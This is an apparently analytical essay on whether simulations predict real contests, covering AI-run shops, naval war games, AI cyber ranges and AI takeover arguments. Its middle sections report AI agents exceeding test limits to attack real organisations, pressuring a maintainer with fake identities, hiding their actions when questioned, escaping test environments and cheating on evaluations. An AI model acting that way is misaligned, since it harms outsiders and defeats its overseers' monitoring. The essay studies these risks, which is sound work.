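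Once the staff had lost interest in tricking Claudius, Anthropic handed it over to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. Within days, according to the *Journal*'s account as quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, it had given away nearly all its stock, bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and ordered a live fish. The reporters were not typical customers, since they set out to break the shop, but the months of profitable trading had been a poor guide to how it would fare with people who had new ideas and a reason to try them.

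Andon Labs used its experience with real vending machines to revise the simulator. In the revised version, *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may overcharge or switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Models start with $500 and run the business for a simulated year. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average balance on the leaderboard, $15,515, compared with $8,018 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a version with several competing machines, the models running them can also deceive each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

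These large improvements include some skill at dealing with dishonest suppliers. But the simulator bases sales on things like the weekday, season, weather and price, so it hardly tests what the journalists did. The scores also depend on how the simulated business works. *AutoVend* (2026) asked AI agents to manage 20 machines with a shared warehouse, where each restocking visit costs money, and four of the five agents did worse than a fixed set of stock-control rules.

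Live tests in 2026 gave mixed results. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. One sent a forged letter on hotel letterhead to make a forbidden request look official, and Vendo rejected it. Vendo had more trouble with the number of requests. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. Petersson told *Fortune* that he doubted humans could do much better than AI at running a vending machine, but acknowledged that many simultaneous requests overwhelm agents.

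Andon Labs has also opened a shop in San Francisco, run by an AI agent called Luna and staffed by humans. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000 and that the founders signed a lease at $7,500 a month. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), citing SFGate, reports that the balance was down to $60,000 after five months and that SFGate's reporter found no other customers there.

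If the rent came out of the same money, it would account for $37,500 of the $40,000 loss, and a human manager might also have struggled. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), which covers the first two weeks of an AI-run café in Stockholm, suggests that the café started better. None of these results shows how much skill transfers from the simulations to the shops, because the models, tools and customers all differed between them. Andon Labs could measure this by running the same agent in both and having it forecast its real sales in advance.

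### The US Navy's games between the wars

The best-known case for rehearsing a whole war comes from the games that the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, held between 1919 and 1941. Officers moved model ships across a floor marked as an ocean, and umpires calculated the damage from printed tables. They played more than 300 games, and the enemy in those that covered a whole campaign was usually Japan. In 1965 Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote to the college that the players had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks.

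That letter is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nimitz was writing two decades after winning, to the institution that had trained him. Officers who had played hundreds of variations could easily remember one that resembled what happened, even if the games had not helped them predict it. He also left out surprises such as Japanese skill at night fighting and the range of Japan's torpedoes, which contributed to heavy American losses in 1942.

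Even when a rehearsal revealed a danger, the Navy didn't always act on it. In a 1932 exercise, Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell's carriers launched a surprise air attack on Pearl Harbor early on a Sunday morning. Japanese carriers did the same in December 1941, while the American battleships were in harbour.

Japan's navy also held war games. In one before the Battle of Midway, according to a well-known Japanese account, the umpire ruled that American bombers had sunk two Japanese carriers, but a senior officer reduced the number of hits and returned one carrier to play. Japan lost four carriers in the battle. As at Millennium Challenge 2002, the organisers had overruled the result they most needed to study. The American victory isn't enough to show that rehearsal works, because both sides rehearsed and the United States built far more ships and aircraft.

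The evidence is stronger for particular decisions. Games at Newport suggested that a carrier's power depended on how many aircraft it could launch in one strike. Joseph Reeves, who had taught there, took command of the fleet's aircraft in 1925 and tested the idea at sea on the carrier *Langley*. By changing how the crew handled aircraft on the deck, he roughly tripled the number the ship could operate. The fleet also held 21 large exercises between 1923 and 1940, in which real ships and crews opposed each other under umpires. The games provided ideas to try, and the exercises made the assumptions in later games more realistic by showing what crews could do.

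This doesn't prove that the Navy would have missed the idea without Newport. Other navies developed carriers with different methods, and American officers also learned from ordinary flying. Still, we can trace the steps from a game to a trial on a real ship and then to a change in practice, though not from the games to victory in the Pacific.

### Alternating rehearsal with real trials

The cases differ mainly in how much the opponent could change and how much real experience went into the preparation.

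| Contest | Fixed | Opponent could change | Real experience used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone racing | Track, aircraft, winning condition | Speed and flight path | 50 seconds for the final correction, plus earlier flights | 15 wins in 25 races |
| Table tennis | Table, ball, scoring | Speed, spin and placement of shots | Repeated rounds of play with people | 13 wins in 29 matches |
| Air combat in the X-62A | Safety rules and type of fight | Manoeuvres within the rules | 21 test flights, with corrections between them | Safe flight, winner undisclosed |
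| Drone interception | Arena, aircraft, exact tracking | Manoeuvres away from the walls | Results from simulation only | 88% caught |
| AI shopkeeper | Very little | Requests, stories and evidence | Months of trade with staff | Profitable with staff, collapse with reporters |
| Interwar naval games | Rules within each game | Almost anything in the real war | 21 large fleet exercises | Useful changes, effect on the war unclear |

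The successes suggest a procedure that a planner can repeat.

1. Rehearse in the simulator and write down what should happen in a real trial, including how opponents should respond.
2. Run a short real trial and compare it with those forecasts.
3. Correct the simulator where the two differ. The Swift team measured the errors and reproduced them, which worked better than adding random variation.
4. Rehearse again, because the best policy in the old simulator may be poor in the corrected one.
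5. Test the new policy against someone who took no part in the earlier rounds.

Each clean test needs new opponents because the policy adapts to the old ones, who may also lose interest, as Anthropic's staff did. The planner therefore has to ration people who haven't played yet. Ten people who can play the other side provide five clean tests if two new ones join each round, but only one if all ten play from the start.

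One round of correction was enough for Swift because the track and the air stayed the same. In a shop or a war, a correction may be out of date by the next trial. If forecast errors don't shrink from round to round, the opponents are probably changing at least as fast as the planner is learning, and more rounds on the same schedule won't help much.

The procedure also needs enough trials. It would take about 100 races to show, by two standard errors, that a policy with Swift's 60% win rate is better than an even match. Rare failures are even harder to detect, since a fault that ruins one contest in twenty has about a 60% chance of never appearing in ten trials. A planner who can run only a handful of trials should choose the conditions most likely to break the plan instead of typical ones. The results will reveal particular faults but won't give a reliable success rate.

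Nobody can fight a small part of a naval war to check the rules of a war game, so the Navy tested parts of its plans in exercises where umpires decided which ships had sunk. Such exercises can correct assumptions about how fast a crew launches aircraft, but not the umpires' assumptions about how many bombs will hit or what the enemy's government will do after losing a fleet.

Trials that the opponent can watch may do harm. Suppose a plan would earn 10 if the planner knew everything, but errors in the simulator initially reduce this by 8. Each real trial halves the remaining errors, but an opponent who watches it learns enough to reduce the plan's earnings by 1.5. The plan then earns 2 with no trials, 4.5 after one and 5 after two, but only 3.5 after four. If the opponent couldn't see the trials, the plan would earn 9.5 after four.

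A planner can reduce this problem by testing the parts separately. An airline that plans to enter a rival's route can practise turning its aircraft round faster on other routes, which reveals little, and keep the new fares secret until the launch. But the airline then can't test how the rival will respond to the fares and the new route together until it has committed itself.

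## Reading results from cyber ranges that have no defenders

Even a small live trial of an attack on a computer network can break the law, damage the target or alert its owner. Researchers therefore use cyber ranges to test how well AI models can carry out such attacks. A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attack and defence.

Much of the public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, often before their release. AISI describes its ranges as networks of computers, services and weaknesses that experts have arranged into a chain. The attacker starts with some access to the network and must follow the chain to a goal. The ranges AISI used in the first half of 2026 had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

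In the two-route game, the attacker secures an average of 4/3 against a defender who can guard either route. With no defender, the attacker takes route N every time and earns 4. A cyber range without defenders measures the second amount. That figure is correct for an unguarded network, but nobody can calculate the 4/3 from it without knowing what a defender would do.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to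 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still getting further as it approached that limit.

Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, a second range that involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure doesn't show how it would handle the equipment.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier version on The Last Ones, 6 successes to 3, could be chance. If the two versions were equally good, their nine successes would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time. The three completions of Cooling Tower, which no model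 had finished before, are better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. It also expected that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they would no longer distinguish between the best models, and planned to add monitoring and a live response to attacks.

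### Zero Energy

The next major range, Zero Energy, had some of those additions. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal. AISI had not planted one either, so a model could not succeed by finding an intended solution.

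Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes a network in three separately managed parts. Internal traffic was encrypted or signed, administrators had a dedicated workstation, and automated endpoint protection software on each machine looked for suspicious activity. The models had to obtain protected password data belonging to the administrator of the research part. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

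| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated technical problem cut it short, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The five-hour time in several headlines was for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The typical run took nearly three times as long. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a success rate somewhat below 100%, since a model that solved the range 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of twelve successes in a row.

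Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. An organisation that considers itself safe because its own experts can't find a way in should take this result seriously.

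Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. It had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature did not work well in the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A router fault let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The models still had no login credentials, but AISI acknowledges that they started from "assumed compromise". It plans to correct this and test models from both outside and inside the network.

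Other differences from real networks could help either side. Zero Energy was small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. Cloud services can add protection, but users and old systems often give attackers an opening. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

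The largest omission was a security team. Endpoint protection ran automatically, but no human or AI agent investigated or responded to the intrusion. Haigh warned against treating the solutions as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", and said they were not evidence that a model "could evade a capable security operations team".

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for the models' abilities, since a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. But the success rate against a real company could be lower than the rate on Zero Energy, because a security team can disconnect a machine or change a password halfway through an attack, and nothing in the range did that.

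### What detection would change

An attack that always succeeds on an undefended range can have very different success rates against defenders. As a rough calculation, suppose the attack takes 32 steps, and each step independently has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm that ends it. The attack then succeeds 72% of the time. With a 5% chance per step it succeeds 19% of the time, and with a 10% chance, 3%.

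A planner can't correct for the missing defenders by counting the alarms an attacker sets off and subtracting the attacks that would have failed, because an attacker has no reason to avoid alarms when nobody responds to them. An attacker that expected a response might avoid the steps that set off the most alarms, or work more slowly, which would give the defenders more time.

The ability to avoid detection may also improve at a different rate from the ability to attack. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on individual tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion. The same two models scored 0% and 100% on Zero Energy. Scores on an undefended range can therefore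 jump with almost no improvement in evasion, a skill that matters against live defenders.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, although AISI calls Zero Energy a hardened network. The findings may differ partly because the two organisations define "hardened" differently. The definition matters because one of the two conditions for the Critical level in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* is that a model can carry out novel attacks on "hardened targets" given only a high-level goal. Comparing such claims requires knowing which protections were running and whether anyone was monitoring them.

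### Tests with active defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested an AI attacker first without a defender and then with one. The attacker, an agent built on a language model, captured 41% of the flags (markers placed on target machines) across eight undefended scenarios on MHBench, an open test platform. It also took over the central administration of the network in every undefended professional exercise they tried. They then repeated some scenarios with a second agent that tightened the machines' security, watched for intrusions and responded during the attack.

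| Scenario | Attacker's result with no defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | All flags | None, with the most effective defence |
| MHBench, 30 machines | All flags | None, with the most effective defence |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines | None |
| Company network exercise | 11 of 13 machines | 6 of 13, at about a third of the speed |

On MHBench, the researchers compared three ways of deploying the defence: one agent on a machine the attacker was likely to pass through, a separate agent on every machine, and a single agent with full control of all the machines.

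In three of the four scenarios, the same attacker succeeded completely without defenders and failed completely with them, so a result from an undefended range can be completely wrong about how an attacker would do against a defended one. But the defenders both closed weaknesses, which changes the network, and reacted to the attacker's moves. A third version of the test, in which the defender secures the machines and then leaves, would show how much of the benefit came from reacting.

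These defenders also had advantages that a company's security team may lack. They were in place from the start and had no other duties. On MHBench they had to hold out for only 60 minutes, while even the fastest solution of Zero Energy took more than five hours. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company, or for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the professional exercises, so a test by people with no stake in the product would be useful.

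Noticing an attack isn't enough to stop it. In the company exercise, a smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 and removed malicious software that Opus 4.6 had left in place. But it failed to change passwords that the attacker could use, and it locked itself out of the system. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. On MHBench, where the defence was simpler, alias2-mini did as well as Opus 4.6.

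Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult as models improve, because attackers and defenders will both get better. An earlier test in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) gives this some support. Each team ran an attacking agent and a defending agent at the same time, both on Claude Sonnet 4, and attackers and defenders did about equally well. But the flat evasion score is some evidence that the two skills need not improve together. An attacker and defender built on the same model may also share blind spots, as two copies of KataGo do.

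### The range that reached the internet

In July 2026 AISI was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using 122 runs of seven models. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and left internet access on so the agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

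In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code. When people questioned the agent in public, it changed its behavior to conceal what it was doing rather than to stop. It edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

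The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and went undetected for up to three days. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff started checking within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, although a few actions had limited effects outside the test. It also admits that in several cases people's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented something worse.

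Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The runs weren't independent, so these rates are less informative than they look. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

AISI's setup contributed to this behavior. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended limits, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. In a September follow-up, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted similar unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

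The designers of a range decide who takes part, but these agents brought in a project maintainer, the users of a website and one another. Neither the maintainer nor the users had a role in the exercise, and one of these people stopped the most serious attempt by refusing a request.

### Real systems mistaken for part of an exercise

Anthropic found similar problems when it reviewed 141,006 past runs of its cyber security evaluations. In three of them, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in a test environment run by Irregular had left a connection open. The models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

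The three models reacted differently when there were signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached working systems and continued the attack. Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet and that its actions would amount to a real attack, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. An unreleased research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, though Anthropic says even this model went further than it should have. The newest model behaved best, but with one case per model this could easily be chance.

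Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations dated back to April, so the earliest breach may have gone unreported for more than three months. OpenAI then said that its models had reached the public internet in the same way during tests by Irregular. Irregular has since fixed the faults and added safeguards.

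Most of the 141,006 runs presumably had no open connection, so the models had no opportunity to attack a real system. The three breaches therefore don't show that such attacks are extremely rare. Estimating how often a model attacks a real system by mistake would require counting only the runs in which it could have done so.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The largest incident began in an OpenAI evaluation of offensive skills, again with safety filters off. Agents escaped the test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* reports that the incident lasted two and a half days and involved 17,600 recorded actions, with no human directing them. Akamai, which sells security services, stresses that the methods were old and familiar, so the breach is evidence of persistence and speed more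 than of new techniques.

Akamai describes a single agent, but METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Those agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation would score them. The other 500 or so took no part, though this doesn't show that they refused to.

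The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July, about five days after it began. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, about nine days after the attack began, and then moved to contain them. The agents as a group continued after reaching a real company's systems.

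All these attacks were discovered, but most had partly succeeded by then. The record is also less reassuring than it seems because it can't include attacks that nobody discovered. The delays matter more than the discovery. AISI took an hour to contain its agents, but they had already been free to act for up to three days. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, concluded that relying on "detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough".

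### Attackers who use agents deliberately

Criminals and spies have also begun to use AI agents to attack real organisations, and these attacks come closest to showing how agents perform against live defences. In July 2026 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a campaign that combined autonomous and manual attacks on more than 460 targets. Unit 42 could confirm only three successes, according to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*.

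Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes a second, much more successful campaign. In August and September, attackers used an open-source framework called Cairn to run 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, and gained access or took data at 10 of them. Unit 42 believes that one person or a small team ran the whole campaign, and concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their sophistication.

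The rise from under 1% to about half does not measure progress, because the attackers, tools and targets all differed between the two campaigns. The first figure also counts only confirmed successes, and in the second campaign someone had gathered information about at least one target beforehand.

A third case shows agents adapting to resistance. From 8 September, agents running on Cairn tried to enter the networks of universities in East Asia. They failed for nearly a full day, with no human telling them what to try next, and then got in through a previously unreported flaw. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) attributes this account to Amazon's security researchers. Whatever defences were in place, nobody shut the agents out in time despite the failed attempts, so for them the live network was much like a range where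 alarms have no consequences.

The main argument against dismissing results from undefended ranges is that many organisations can't watch their networks around the clock. Haigh considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. According to Diario TI, he also said that such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

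Reports of real attacks have their own bias, because attackers who protect their systems are less likely to appear in them. Unit 42 could study the July campaign because an agent had accidentally exposed the attacker's files, and Amazon found a Cairn control panel that required no password. More careful attackers may also be better at breaking into other people's systems.

### Drawing conclusions from a range

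A result from an undefended range supports the claim that a model can find and complete a route through a similar network if nobody interferes. It also supports comparisons between models that had the same budget and starting point. For an organisation with nobody watching its network, such a result may be close to the answer it needs. An organisation with a good security team can conclude that it now depends more heavily on that team, but it can't conclude how often the team would fail to stop the model.

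Readers need to check how the model succeeded before accepting even the narrow claim. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw agents look up published solutions. Zero Energy ran without internet access, so the models could not look up answers during the test, but the router fault still gave them a shortcut AISI had not intended.

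Evaluators could learn more from their existing ranges by recording when a typical security system would first have raised an alarm, even if nobody responds to it. Suppose the first serious alarm comes two hours into a 15-hour attack. A team that needs one hour to contain an intrusion has plenty of time, but a team that doesn't check its alarms until the next morning may have almost none. If the first alarm comes in the final half-hour, neither team can stop the attack.

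Evaluators should next run the same range with and without a defender, keeping the attacker, the time limit and the network's initial state the same. The defenders should include people, and some attackers should know they are being watched. Part of the test should start without the defenders' knowledge, because they would otherwise be watching for an attack. The test would measure success against one kind of security team, and evaluators would have to repeat it when either side got better models.

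## Whether an AI could rehearse a plan against human society

On a cyber range, an AI can practise attacking a company's network as often as its testers like. Some writers on AI risk fear that a future AI could rehearse a plan against human society in much the same way. The AI they describe is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and it tries to take power from people who would stop it if they could. In the strongest version of the claim, it practises in simulation until it can succeed on its first real attempt.

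Whether an AI could rehearse a plan against human society matters because people usually make dangerous technology safer by learning from accidents. If a misaligned AI had to learn by trial and error, its early mistakes could warn people and give them time to respond, but an AI that could rehearse its whole plan in private might give no warning.

### Why a simulator needs real data first

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disputes the claim. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in late 2023, he argues that chess has misled people. A chess program can look many moves ahead because it knows the rules and the whole position, but most practical problems depend on facts that the planner lacks. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in search of a good light-bulb filament, and startups release rough products early because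 they can't deduce what customers want. Lee also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued against central planning in 1945 on the grounds that much useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people and firms. Lee argues that computing power can't replace this knowledge.

Isaac King, a reader, replied in a comment on Understanding AI that the real world also follows fairly simple rules, the laws of physics, and differs from chess mainly in having vastly more possible moves. He thought planning was still possible with hidden information, since a planner can give each possible reply a probability and choose the move with the best expected result.

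That works if the planner can list the replies and knows roughly how likely each is, but in an open-world contest an opponent can make a move nobody has listed.

Lee answered King in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. He accepts that simulation can work for simple physical tasks. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation, and it could then solve a real Rubik's Cube, with some caveats. But no computer can follow every atom of a rocket, so simulator designers have to leave things out, and they need real launches to learn which omissions are harmless. Engineers might forget, for example, that sloshing fuel can push a rocket off course. If they knew enough to include this in the simulator, they could probably have designed the rocket to cope with it.

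Lee's example of a contest between people is a Chinese plan to invade Taiwan. The planners would need to know the morale of both armies, whether the defenders had weapons China hadn't discovered, and whether American voters would support intervention. They couldn't work these things out from first principles or hold practice invasions to collect data, so building the simulator would require the experience that rehearsal was supposed to replace.

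### Chaos, and people with AI tools

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that AI systems will far outperform people at many tasks. They doubt that this would help much with plans that take years, because forecast errors tend to grow with time until even the best model does no better than a rule of thumb.

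Suppose an error in measuring the present doubles every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold, which takes about 20 days. A planner who measures everything twice as accurately gains only two more days, and one who measures it a thousand times as accurately gains 20. If society behaves like this, an AI much more intelligent than its opponents could foresee events only a little further ahead than they could.

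Barak and Edelman also see a practical obstacle to training a long-range planner. If every action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, about 35% of practice runs survive ten actions, but fewer than three in 100,000 survive a hundred, so the learner almost never sees a successful run. A planner in the real world also can't return to an earlier point and try a different action, as AlphaZero could in chess.

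They try to support the point about foresight with test scores from the Swedish army. The chief executives of large companies had scored 6.7 on average as recruits, compared with 7.4 for doctors, so setting long-term strategy seems to depend less on quick reasoning. This is weak evidence, because the scores compare people within a fairly narrow range, and we can infer little from them about a system that could read every document a company had ever produced.

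Barak and Edelman's other argument, which doesn't depend on chaos, is that an AI that tried to take over would face people with AI tools of their own. They imagine one firm run entirely by AI and another with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers. The second would have most of the benefits of AI, because engineering can be checked piece by piece, and they doubt that an AI chief executive would add much.

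Lee takes up the same idea in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. A person playing chess against a program can make the moves that a second copy of the program recommends, and then has about an even chance of winning. Lee therefore asks whether the best AI would be much smarter than humans advised by the second-best one.

This defence assumes that people can trust their advisers. If the second-best AI came from similar training, it might share the first one's aims, or just its blind spots, as the AI shopkeeper's manager did. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the view that controlling AI systems would be enough without aligning them.

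In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason to doubt that games are a good guide. They compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improved through a loop in which better performance produced better data, but AlphaZero needed hours and the cars needed more than two decades, because each expansion onto public roads had to be safe. To learn something new about society, an AI would probably have to experiment on people, and societies limit such experiments.

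Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human performance in both areas is already close to the limit set by chance.

### Planning without a model of everything

These objections are strong against a planner that has to simulate all of society, but a planner might choose a plan that needs much less simulation. When Lee put the problem of trial and error to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could search through many possible designs and pick one that works despite the uncertainty, as Lego bricks click together without anyone measuring them. Plans can also work despite uncertainty. For example, a government that stores a year's supply of fuel doesn't need to predict which supplier will cut it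 off.

King says he couldn't predict a single move Magnus Carlsen would play against him, but he can predict that Carlsen would win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* goes further and argues that a program can beat every human without understanding every position better than they do. So it isn't enough for a sceptic to show that an AI would misunderstand some parts of society.

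However, both players start a chess game with the same pieces, whereas Lee points out that a rogue AI would begin with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Skill can make up for some of that disadvantage. The essay on Stockfish mentions that the program Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, after starting two pawns down, but by the usual piece values two pawns are only about a twentieth of a player's starting material.

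*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky, suggests how an AI might overcome a larger disadvantage. A very large number of copies, each only about as capable as a person, could work together to gather resources before any open conflict. This argument assumes much less foresight than the strongest claim does. But the copies would have to cooperate for a long time without being caught, and people would have more opportunities to notice.

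A planner could also learn from existing records. A commenter on Lee's essay observed that engineers build skyscrapers using what earlier engineers recorded, not by watching prototypes collapse, and that even a new design usually stands up the first time. The commenter asked why, if good records can reduce the number of trials to one, they couldn't reduce it to none. A dangerous AI wouldn't need to avoid trials altogether, as long as it needed only a few and could finish them before people responded.

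The skyscraper is a fair counterexample to the idea that complicated projects always require failures. But engineers base their safety margins on long experience of how steel behaves, and steel, unlike people, doesn't adapt to their plans. Records of people can also mislead in ways that are hard to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool made by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions on the old records relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

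Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a sufficiently intelligent system to need far less trial and error than people do. Lee quotes their "best wild guess", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that a superintelligent AI could understand the design language of DNA within a week. They infer that it could then create organisms for its own purposes.

Lee thinks this conflicts with an earlier part of the book, where Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can't control how an AI turns out, because they grow it through training instead of designing it. They compare this with evolution, whose results nobody, however clever, could have predicted in detail. Lee asks why living things should then be predictable to an AI.

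The conflict is real but not decisive, because an engineer can sometimes achieve a result without predicting every detail. People bred useful animals for thousands of years without understanding genetics, but they did it by trial and error, which the AI is supposed to avoid. Yudkowsky and Soares could be right that greater intelligence would remove most of the need for experiments, but a wild guess about a system that doesn't exist gives little support to a one-week timetable.

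### Waymo since Lee's essay

Lee used the self-driving car company Waymo to show the value and limits of simulation. By 2021, Waymo's software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Its cars crashed much less often than human drivers, but they didn't carry passengers on freeways without a safety driver, and they had trouble following directions from police officers and firefighters. Lee thought following directions was especially hard to simulate because it required a model of the officer's mind.

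Waymo has passed the first of these limits. In November 2025 it began offering the public driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. It had first tested such trips with its own employees for almost two years, so this doesn't show that simulation can replace real experience.

There is less evidence about the second limit. When a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service. The company explained that its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm this, and too many had asked at once. Each car could handle a dark light, but the system had trouble when hundreds of cars encountered them at the same time, a kind of failure that is easy to leave out of a simulator that tests one car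 at a time.

So AI's current limits may not be permanent. But Waymo could gather data openly, with regulators' permission and its staff's help, while an AI planning to act against people would have to hide why it wanted the data.

### Evidence on persuasion

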